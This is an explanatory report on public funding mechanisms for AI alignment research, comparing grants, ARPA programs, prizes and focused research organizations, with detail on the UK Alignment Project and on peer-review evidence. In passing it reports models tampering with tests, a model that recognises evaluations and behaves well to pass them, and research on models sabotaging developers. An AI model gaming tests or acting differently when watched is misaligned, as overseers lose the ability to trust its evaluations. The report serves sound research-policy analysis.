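# Funding mechanisms for government alignment research: ARPA programs, prizes and focused research organizations

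## Alignment research and the ways a government can pay for research

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. The field exists because developers don't write a modern AI model's behavior by hand. They train the model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well, and it can score well for reasons they never had in mind. Interpretability researchers study those numbers and the computations they produce to find out why a model gives its answers. Other researchers design training methods and the tests that go with them. Much of their trouble comes from the gap between what developers want and what they can measure. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests can learn to tamper with the tests. Theorists look for guarantees, and some work on formal verification, which means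 proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, not just the inputs somebody tested. The tools planned in *Safeguarded AI*, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), would let fleets of AI agents produce software with such proofs attached.

AI companies do much of this work, since they own the largest models and the computers to run experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Outside the companies, most of the money seems to come from philanthropists. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and growing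 the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The best-guess figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of such donors, add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, though that total counts some money twice and covers much besides alignment. Governments spend far less. The UK's two main alignment programs come to about £86 million (roughly $115 million), part of it from companies and charities. In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave more than that in a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, which said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it would spend the money on alignment theory and rigorous experiments.

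### Why a government might pay

The usual economic argument for government funding is that research results are a public good. One developer can use a published result without leaving less for others, and nobody can keep non-payers from using it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method for catching deceptive models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $3 million. The method is worth $30 million to the industry, but a developer that paid for it alone would recover only $3 million, so each does better to wait for a rival to pay. Society gains from research whenever the total benefit exceeds the cost, but a company acting alone pays only when its own benefit does. The total also includes benefits to people who never buy an AI product but could be harmed by a badly behaved system, and no company can charge them for the research. A developer could keep the method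 secret to gain an edge, but then the other nine would go without it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research, because such research mostly produces ideas, which spill over to competitors, and its costs fall up front. Without measurements, this kind of reasoning can't support a much stronger claim. The paper calls public grants essential, but it also suggests making AI developers buy insurance through a body that they or their insurers own in common, so that the developers in effect pay for safety research together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) instead proposes that the leading companies coordinate their safety research, since competition could push them into a race to the bottom. Both remedies address the free-rider problem without a state research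 budget, so the public-good argument alone does not establish that taxpayers should pay.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes the argument more exact by examining where in the industry the incentive fails. It uses a game-theoretic model in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushed the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier could spend too little, because its customers and their users kept part of the gain from its safety work. Most alignment work happens at the supplier, where the language model is trained. Because the analysis is theoretical, it shows how the incentive can fail but not how large the failure is.

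### The reply that companies will do it anyway

Companies already have strong reasons to make their models reliable. An AI agent that ignores instructions is a bad product, and one that damages a customer's business could lead to a lawsuit. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo asking the US government for more research funding, Kraprayoon (2025) acknowledges that companies have an incentive to prevent failures that reduce their revenue, such as chatbots giving bad customer service. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI companies concentrate their safety work on alignment and pre-release testing, and give less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. This suggests that alignment is one of the safety topics companies neglect least.

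The disagreement depends on whether the kind of alignment that sells today is the kind later systems will need. If future failures resemble present ones, customers will notice them and companies will pay to fix them. But if a future model behaves well only when it detects a test, customers won't notice the problem until late. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that runs one of the two British programs, thinks today's methods for training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for tomorrow's systems. A critic quoted in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) complains that alignment work at companies often becomes "product development in disguise." The gaps Kraprayoon names are costly basic research on abilities that models develop unexpectedly, protection of AI infrastructure against hostile states, and failures that arise when many AI agents interact and nobody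 is clearly liable.

Some companies concede part of this. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* said that labs like OpenAI are best placed for work that needs the newest models and a great deal of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It added that conceptual and theoretical work outside the labs would matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the UK fund it joined. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, similarly argued that AI companies invest substantially in model safety but the field also needs independent institutions to evaluate it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training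 service. These sums are small, and companies have reputational reasons to give them.

Anthropic's 6% figure is also inconclusive. It is one company's estimate for one week, and a small share of a very large computing budget can exceed what any university has.

A harder objection is that if donors will spend more than a billion dollars a year, they may end up supplying the public good without the state. But more than half of the philanthropic money expected for 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, so a few dozen grantmakers have a great deal of influence over which ideas get tried. Coefficient Giving reported that its impact was limited mainly by staff time rather than money. A government could add a second set of grantmakers, and it could fund checks on companies by people who don't work for them. The case for public money therefore looks strongest for theory, independent testing and failures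 that do not yet show up in products. It looks weakest for the reliability of products already on sale, where a grant is most likely to replace money that a company would have spent anyway.

### Five ways to pay, and five questions about them

A government can pay for research in several ways. An investigator-initiated grant funds a project that a researcher proposed and reviewers ranked. In the ARPA model, named after the US defense agency now called DARPA, a program manager on a fixed term sets a technical goal, picks the teams and can redirect or end their work. An inducement prize is a reward that the funder announces in advance and pays only to whoever meets a stated goal or ranks best. A focused research organization (FRO) is an independent, full-time team with a limited lifetime and money to build one defined tool, dataset or method that neither a university group nor a company would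 build. A government can also hire researchers itself and run an in-house laboratory, as the UK does at the AI Security Institute, a directorate of its science and technology ministry.

Kraprayoon would match the funding instrument to the maturity of the technology, using small, fast grants for basic research, FROs where researchers can define clear milestones, and DARPA for ambitious, high-risk work. Such advice depends on how the instruments differ, and five questions help compare them.

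Depending on the funding mechanism, the researcher, an official, or whoever writes the rules of a prize may choose the problem. This choice matters more in alignment than in a settled field because alignment researchers disagree about which problems are central.

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but no comparable test settles whether an interpretability method has correctly explained a model. Whether such research counts as a success therefore depends on who judges it.

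Funding mechanisms differ in when they pay. Prizes pay after the work is done, and a researcher without savings or a rich employer cannot work for two years on the chance of winning one. Funders can also split the payment. Resolution's grant has a $108 million base and a further $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

When a project fails, the loss falls mostly on whoever paid before the results came in. A grant agency loses its money, while a prize sponsor loses little and the losing contestants cover their own expenses.

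Funding mechanisms differ in how quickly they let research change course. AI models improve within months, so a research plan can become outdated before its funding ends. ARIA canceled a planned funding call in Safeguarded AI after AI progressed faster than projected. A three-year grant written before that unexpected progress would often have continued to its end.

| Mechanism | Who chooses the problem | Who judges success | When payment comes | Who bears the cost of failure | How fast the work can change course |
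|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator-initiated grant | The researcher, subject to reviewers' ranking | Other researchers, mainly at the next application | Before the results | The funder | Researchers can adjust their methods; the funder usually waits for the grant to end |
| ARPA program | The program manager | The program manager, against milestones | In stages, as the work proceeds | The funder, which can stop early | Quickly, if the manager chooses |
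| Inducement prize | Whoever writes the rules | Judges or a test fixed in advance | After the result | Mostly the contestants | Contestants can switch methods freely; the goal stays put |
| Focused research organization | Its founders and funder, at the start | The funder, against the promised tool or dataset | During a fixed term | The funder | Methods quickly, the goal rarely |
| In-house laboratory | Officials and the laboratory's leaders | The same agency, sometimes with outside review | Continuously, as salaries and equipment | The government | Quickly on paper; staff skills change more slowly |

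Real programs mix these features. An agency can run a prize inside an ARPA program, and an in-house laboratory can give grants to outsiders, as the AI Security Institute does.

The main government efforts as of December 2026 were these:

- The Alignment Project (UK) awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries from a fund of more than £27 million, as announced by the UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*; Canadian and Australian public bodies also back it.
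- Safeguarded AI (UK), ARIA's £59 million program, took on a narrower plan in May 2026, with a focus on verification tools and cybersecurity.
- Scaling Trust (UK), another ARIA program, was open for funding in October 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.
- The AI Security Institute (UK) has done its own research on advanced AI alongside its grants, under its present name since February 2025.
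- AI Forge (US), from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, is to fund university-led research on interpretability, on keeping control of AI systems and on their resistance to attack.
- NSF X-Labs (US) is a program for independent research organizations; NSF's spending on AI research of every kind exceeds $700 million a year, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*.
- CAISSI (US), at the standards agency NIST, has the task of testing commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*; the "super intelligence" in its name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026.

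## Is choosing the right problem the bottleneck in alignment research?

If alignment researchers fail mostly by working on the wrong problems, then the most important feature of a funding mechanism is who chooses the problem. People who think researchers do fail this way often call the field preparadigmatic.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a research community takes as its model of good work. A paradigm gives researchers examples to copy and a supply of problems that probably have solutions. Kuhn called the work that follows "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start again from the foundations and disagree even about which facts matter. Before Newton, for example, several schools of optics had their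 own accounts of light, and each stressed the observations that its account explained best. Alignment may be like the pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, that Kuhn warned may not be puzzles at all because nothing guarantees that they have a solution.

### What researchers mean by taste

Without a paradigm to supply problems, researchers have to rely on what they call taste. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah defined it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Many researchers use the word more broadly, for any judgment call that has no obvious right answer, such as which odd result to investigate or when to give up. In both senses, taste is the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in.

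*You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk about why so few scientists do great work, argues that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, said time travel was not an important problem, however large its consequences, because nobody had one. Choosing a good problem therefore requires judging both how much a solution would matter and whether anyone can get started.

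People can be good at choosing problems without having much technical skill, and vice versa. Hamming described a colleague, Bill Pfann, who had a dim idea for what became zone melting, a way of purifying crystals. Pfann knew little mathematics and was not very articulate, but with some help on the computing he won the field's prizes. Other friends of Hamming's worked as hard or harder but achieved less because they misapplied their effort.

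Research taste also differs from forecasting ability. Forecasters answer other people's questions and can have hundreds of answers graded within a year. A researcher has to come up with the question, may wait years to find out whether it was a good one, and never learns what would have happened with the projects they turned down. A good forecaster might tell a funder that a proposed method has a 20% chance of working, but the funder still wouldn't know whether success would matter or whether there is a better project that nobody has proposed.

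### The argument for putting problem choice first

The full argument has four steps:

1. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems are central.
2. So most of the variation in what projects are worth comes from the choice of problem.
3. Few people choose well, and outsiders cannot easily tell who they are.
4. So a government should judge a funding mechanism mainly by whose judgment it uses.

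*The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about recruitment rather than government money. Wentworth thinks most of the field is "streetlighting," or working on easy problems, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. The essay imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its sensors or overseers have the wrong picture. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and leaves for other work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer, and has some toy results after the same few months. Funders can see Bob's results but not whether they bear on humanity's survival, so they keep paying him, and over the years the field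 fills with people like Bob. Wentworth grants that under this model the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones.

There is good evidence that researchers disagree about which problems to work on. *Our priority research areas*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), set out two broad goals: to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and to build systems that don't try. Few people in the field would object to either goal, but AISI then divided the work into questions for many disciplines, from theory to experiment, and referred applicants to other lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in technical AI safety, named 21 research areas. It starred its favorites, which included controlling models that might be trying to sabotage their developers, and set a higher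 bar for others. Researchers also disagree about how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. According to *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, Wentworth guessed that the field was perhaps three paradigms away from the right one.

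But disagreement about which problem is best doesn't show that the choice matters much. Ten problems could be about equally valuable, and then it would cost little to pick the wrong one. To see what the argument needs, write the value of a project as V = I × E, where I is what a full solution would be worth and E is the share of it that the team achieves. If I and E vary independently, then

Var(log V) = Var(log I) + Var(log E),

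where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity is spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best problems are worth 100 times as much as the worst, and strong teams get three times as far as weak ones. Then nearly all the variation comes from the choice of problem. If the problems differ by a factor of three, and only teams with special equipment get anywhere, nearly all of it comes from E. A survey of researchers' opinions could not tell a funder which case is the real one.

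Wentworth thinks I and E are not independent, since most people achieve almost nothing on the problems that matter most. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization by tractability, which is close to Hamming's view. The disagreement depends on whether anyone has a reasonable attack on the hard problems. Wentworth thinks some people do, notably physicists, who "immediately see footholds" where others flinch and turn to something easier. The reviewer thought the essay mostly showed someone who likes physics-style approaches complaining that the average researcher has different taste.

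That complaint also casts doubt on the claim that few people choose problems well. Without an agreed test, people tend to credit good taste to those who share their own. Even a strong scientist can misjudge a colleague's work up close. Hamming admitted that he would have fired a physicist named Clogston. Clogston's manager kept him on, and Clogston produced a new kind of cable and then a steady stream of good ideas.

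### Three kinds of alignment work

Some alignment problems leave less room for these disputes than others. A problem is well-posed if people with different views of the field could agree in advance on what would count as solving it, and could check whether it had been solved. Otherwise it is ill-posed. A well-posed problem can still be hard or unimportant.

Interpretability has mostly been ill-posed, and its recent history is the best evidence that problem choice matters. The field began by studying single neurons, the units in a network that activate when the input matches some pattern. Some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained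 a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the network's activity as a longer list of features, each meant to represent one concept.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how one team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by the usual measure, which is how closely they reproduce the original network's activity while using few features at a time. In hindsight the team thought it had made "significant tactical errors," because nobody could say what a better score was useful for. The same researchers learned more when they switched to tasks with an outside check. For example, they had predicted that detectors built from the new features would work better on unfamiliar data, and the detectors mostly did not. The team then gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering networks and turned to problems whose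 solutions would help safety sooner.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026, from a long-term program of fully understanding networks to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This was partly because the models had changed. They now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers who read that reasoning may miss more. They have also attacked real computer systems, and someone needs to find out why. This complicates the idea that taste is a fixed gift, since a problem that was a poor choice in 2023 can become a good one when the models change.

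Meanwhile, other researchers were questioning the reason for using sparse autoencoders. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that the field had misread its founding evidence. Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit that introduced superposition in 2019, and Cammarata now thinks it showed ordinary generalization. When Cammarata trained an improved version of the old image network, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main job. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata says these figures depend on what counts as one job. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning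 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found some practical support. Single neurons identified harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than detectors trained on labeled examples.

If Cammarata is right, many capable people spent years trying to untangle networks that were not tangled. Losing that much work to a bad choice would strengthen the claim that the value of research depends on the choice of problem. It would not show that a funder could have identified the people who would choose well, because those who made the mistake were among the most experienced in the field. Leading teams at two companies also moved away from seeking complete understanding of networks at about the time Cammarata came to think it more reachable.

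In research that trains and tests models, choosing an approach may not require rare judgment, at least when people have already fixed the target and the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and kept improving them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not help. Chen and colleagues named human researchers' time as the bottleneck for this kind of work, which they contrasted with hard-to-supervise problems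 such as eliciting latent knowledge.

People had still chosen the benchmarks, and a benchmark can mislead. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's misbehavior rate fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team weakened that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. The tests were well-posed, but they no longer measured what people cared about, which was whether the model would behave when nobody was testing it.

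Formal verification has the most exact goals. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order." A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so the programmer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Once the specification is right, a computer can check any proposed proof without anyone judging its author's taste. People still need judgment to decide what to specify. It is fairly easy to state exactly that a program never reads a certain file, but no accepted formula captures "this model does not deceive its users."

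"Preparadigmatic" therefore fits only parts of alignment research. Verification belongs to an established branch of computer science with its own standards of success. Benchmark work looks much like Kuhn's puzzle-solving, and Cammarata wants interpretability to become "rapid normal science" too. The term fits best where no one can yet say what success would look like, as with supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It also fits the question of which benchmarks to trust, which is ill-posed even when the benchmarks are not. A second reviewer of Wentworth's essay liked it more but doubted that the field should be seen as an attempt to solve a single given problem. In that reviewer's view, researchers with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity toward a deeper scientific understanding.

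### Other candidates for the bottleneck

The obvious other candidate for the bottleneck is access to the newest models and the computers that run them. An outside researcher with the same idea about Sonnet 4.5 could not have tested it, because Anthropic does not publish the model's internals. A team at Google DeepMind attributed the success of Lindsey's team both to great research taste and to access, since Lindsey's team was among the first to look inside new models and could read private training records. It also thought that this access made a poor choice of problem matter less, because there was so much left to find. A government that funded people with good judgment but no access would be supporting only one of these two factors.

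Others think the field mainly needs more people. Woods and Ace argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that any new researcher might be a year away from the crucial insight. A commenter objected that the number of people in a field is a poor guide to its progress. Wentworth holds nearly the opposite view to Woods and Ace. Student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have brought many people into alignment. Wentworth thinks most of these recruits lack the skill to make progress on the hard problems, which takes roughly the level of a physics postdoc. The reviewer who disliked Wentworth's essay said it was wrong about the technical background of the scholars at MATS, a training program for such newcomers. The number of researchers matters most where the work divides into many well-defined tasks, such as building tests or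 checking whether a fix carries over to other models.

Time could also be the bottleneck. Google DeepMind thinks human-level AI might arrive in two to five years and gives extra weight to work that would produce results by then. A deadline like that changes which problems are worth working on, because a theory that needs fifteen years could be the best choice in the long run and still come too late.

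Removing one of these limits can achieve nothing if another remains. A well-chosen experiment is no use to a researcher who lacks the model access to run it, and a huge computing budget is wasted on a pointless measure. The evidence for each limit is mostly testimony from people who face it. A funder could get better evidence by giving model access to a random half of its qualified applicants and comparing the two halves' results, though someone would still have to judge the work on ill-posed problems.

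### From scarce judgment to a choice of mechanism

Even if few people are good at choosing research problems, a government shouldn't necessarily look for one excellent judge. Officials are outsiders, and if outsiders can't recognize good choosers, officials will have trouble picking a program manager. Suppose one candidate in ten chooses well and officials pick no better than chance. A single manager has a 10% chance of being good. With ten managers, each holding a tenth of the budget, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The expected share of the money that goes to good choosers is 10% either way. Splitting the budget lowers the risk of funding no good choosers, but each manager gets only a tenth of the budget, which may be too little for work that needs a large team.

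A funder could also worry less about picking the right problem and more about correcting mistakes early. Google DeepMind advises researchers who follow their curiosity to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, then look for an objective task that confirms what they found, and usually to drop the project if they can't find one. The team excused Lindsey's group from these limits because of that group's access and taste, which implies that rules can partly substitute for taste. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs can hardly ever be justified in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand how their theories would change the world.

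Quick correction works well when a problem has a trustworthy test, so whose judgment picked the project matters less to a funder. On ill-posed problems, an early lack of results can mean that the project was a bad idea or only that the problem is hard. A manager who stops every project without results after a few months would soon stop the bad ones, but would also stop good projects that need more time, such as Alice's.

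## Investigator-initiated grants and peer review

Most science agencies let researchers choose their own problems, then ask other researchers which proposals deserve money, rather than relying on a few good judges. Investigator-initiated grants therefore depend on applicants choosing good problems and reviewers recognizing them.

### How a grant round works

An agency publishes a call that sets the subject, the size of the grants and a deadline. Researchers submit proposals, each with a plan and a budget. The agency sends each proposal to outside experts, who score it, and usually gathers a panel to discuss the scores and rank the proposals. It then funds them in ranked order until the money runs out. Winners typically get three to five years of support through their university and report about once a year. The agency rarely ends a grant because of disappointing results.

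*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* reports that panels at the American Institute of Biological Sciences assessed about 25 applications in two days, which left well under an hour for each. A median of 10 reviewers scored each application, and the institute averaged the scores. It funded 227 of 2,063 applications, or 11%.

Because entry is open, a funder receives proposals from people it has never met. Grants also pay for doctoral students and postdocs, who learn by doing research under someone experienced. Most scientific fields have grown this way.

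A grant round also makes many bets at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 60 projects has a 5% chance of an important result. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If all 60 instead rest on one assumption that has an even chance of being true, and each has a 10% chance of success if it is, each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 50%. A round is therefore worth much less if its reviewers' preferences lead them to choose projects that rest on the same assumption.

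### Can reviewers pick the best projects?

Agencies rely heavily on peer review but have done little to test it. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports that the latest review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, found "little empirical evidence" on the effects of peer review. The largest studies use records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which converts reviewers' scores into percentiles. Lower percentiles are better, so a proposal at the 10th percentile did better than about 90% of its competitors.

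Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, linked more than 130,000 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 to the papers, citations and patents that followed. Even after adjusting for the applicant's record and institution, they found that a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the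 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, 17% produced no citations.

The two results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, a score ten percentile points better was associated with about 96 more citations per grant, which is a lot when half the grants got fewer than 128. But individual grants typically differed from the number their score predicted by about 600 citations. An agency that funds thousands of grants could gain something from such scores, but one that funds 60 could easily miss the gain, because the average of 60 grants would vary by nearly 80 citations through chance alone. Part of the 96 probably does not reflect reviewers' judgment, because papers gathered more citations in later years, when NIH was also stricter.

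Neither study includes proposals that NIH rejected, so they can't show how well reviewers separate good proposals from bad ones. Citations are also a doubtful measure of success in alignment research, because a popular method would count as a success even if it turned out to be a detour, as some researchers now regard sparse autoencoders.

Scores may predict so little because they depend heavily on who gives them. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, by the formula

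R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the reliability of one review and R is the reliability of the average of k reviews. At the Research Council of Norway r was 0.23 and an application got about 3.5 reviews, so R was about 0.5. The usual threshold for good reliability is 0.75. Reaching it would take 11 reviewers per application there, and between 8 and 14 at the other funders.

Replacing reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement, since consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in it. Most of the rest arose from how a particular reviewer reacted to a particular proposal. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had expected. This may be because specialists notice issues on which informed people differ.

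In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications that NIH eventually funded. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality, but there was little difference in quality to agree about. Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether poorer applications deserved funding in 81–82% of cases, but on only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found generally very high agreement among the experts, almost always three, who assessed each proposal to one of the European Union's research schemes.

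This evidence suggests that funders should trust reviewers to reject bad proposals but trust them much less to rank the good ones, which is why some people favor choosing among the good ones by lottery. It is less clear that alignment reviewers can reliably identify bad proposals. Biomedical reviewers agree on weak proposals partly because they share standards, such as how many patients a trial needs. Two alignment researchers might agree that a proof is sloppy but disagree about whether a whole line of work, such as debate, is worth pursuing.

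### Novel proposals and long-term funding

Reviewers also seem to mark down unusual ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant round at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Random assignment kept the most unusual proposals from being steered to the harshest reviewers. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. If alignment researchers behave the same way, a funder that sends each proposal to the nearest expert will get harsher reviews as well as noisier ones.

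The experiment doesn't show that the novel proposals deserved better scores, since many new ideas fail. The novelty penalty could also work differently in alignment, where most approaches are only a few years old and reviewers have fewer established ideas to defend.

A funder can choose people instead of projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder in the US, does this for biomedical scientists. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time, usually renewed them at least once and let them change direction. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won early-career prizes and worked mainly on ordinary NIH grants. The study weighted the prize winners so that their earlier record resembled that of the HHMI scientists. After appointment, the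 HHMI scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

The weighting can't rule out that HHMI picked people who were about to succeed anyway, and an HHMI appointment brings money and prestige as well as freedom. The model would also be hard to copy for alignment, because HHMI chooses among biologists with ten or more years of published work that other biologists know how to judge. Few alignment researchers have such a record, and a funder that required one would mostly choose people who had established themselves in another field.

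### The Alignment Project

The largest government test of investigator-initiated grants in alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its founding backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, ARIA and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, though backers could give more. Companies could seek venture capital instead.

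Applicants had six weeks to submit an initial application of at most about 1,200 words on the problem, the deliverables and the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the project was likely to produce something others could use) and the team's ability to deliver. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal had to pass all five. This rule disadvantages unusual projects. If an unusual but good proposal had an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would have only a 33% chance of passing them all.

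UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. With £27 million in the fund, the average grant is about £450,000.

UK AISI's own staff made the largest cut to the pool of entries. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, wrote that he and the alignment team had reviewed all the entries and found about 100 very promising, and he appealed for another £13–17 million to fund them. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a Research Sponsor, an expert from the institute. The institute kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the full proposals so that they could not argue for projects they had helped to shape. A selection board made the final decisions, and each backer could also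 score proposals by its own criteria. The guidance did not explain how the institute chose the panel's members.

Independent peer reviewers therefore considered only 101 proposals, at a stage where the biomedical evidence suggests that reviewers' rankings are least reliable. A small team that had also written the research agenda made the most important judgment, and in this respect the project already partly resembled an ARPA program.

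By February 2026 the institute had raised £12 million more, enough for about 27 of the 60 projects at the average size. OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million of it, said its money had no influence on selection and paid for more projects that experts had already vetted. A grant round makes late contributions easy because the list of good proposals already exists. Backers could also fund particular projects. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program funded the projects of two researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Canada, according to Amii (2026).

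Supervision was tighter than in an ordinary grant. Recipients typically had monthly calls with their sponsor, and the institute paid them monthly in arrears after they reported on milestones. It recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 when it paid for them itself. The calls and reports let a funder notice trouble early, but payment in arrears is awkward for a small nonprofit without savings. These terms also weaken one of the main strengths of grants, because the money could pay a doctoral student for project work but not for a four-year doctorate. The roughly 700 teams the institute turned down at the first stage got no individual feedback, so newcomers among them learned little about what a good alignment proposal looks like.

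The process was also slower than planned. The institute had meant to tell applicants the result by 19 November 2025, sixteen weeks after launch. It announced the awards in February, though winners may have heard sooner.

### Steering a grant round

Critics of peer review say that panels favor familiar work, and the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues supports them. A funder that knows the field can set the direction itself instead of leaving it to the panel. UK AISI published a list of research areas and said it had deliberately focused on those that it thought AI safety researchers "currently underrate." Because the list was divided by discipline, economists and cognitive scientists could find questions in their own terms. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, for example, included the question of how to correct for the systematic mistakes of the people whose judgments train AI models.

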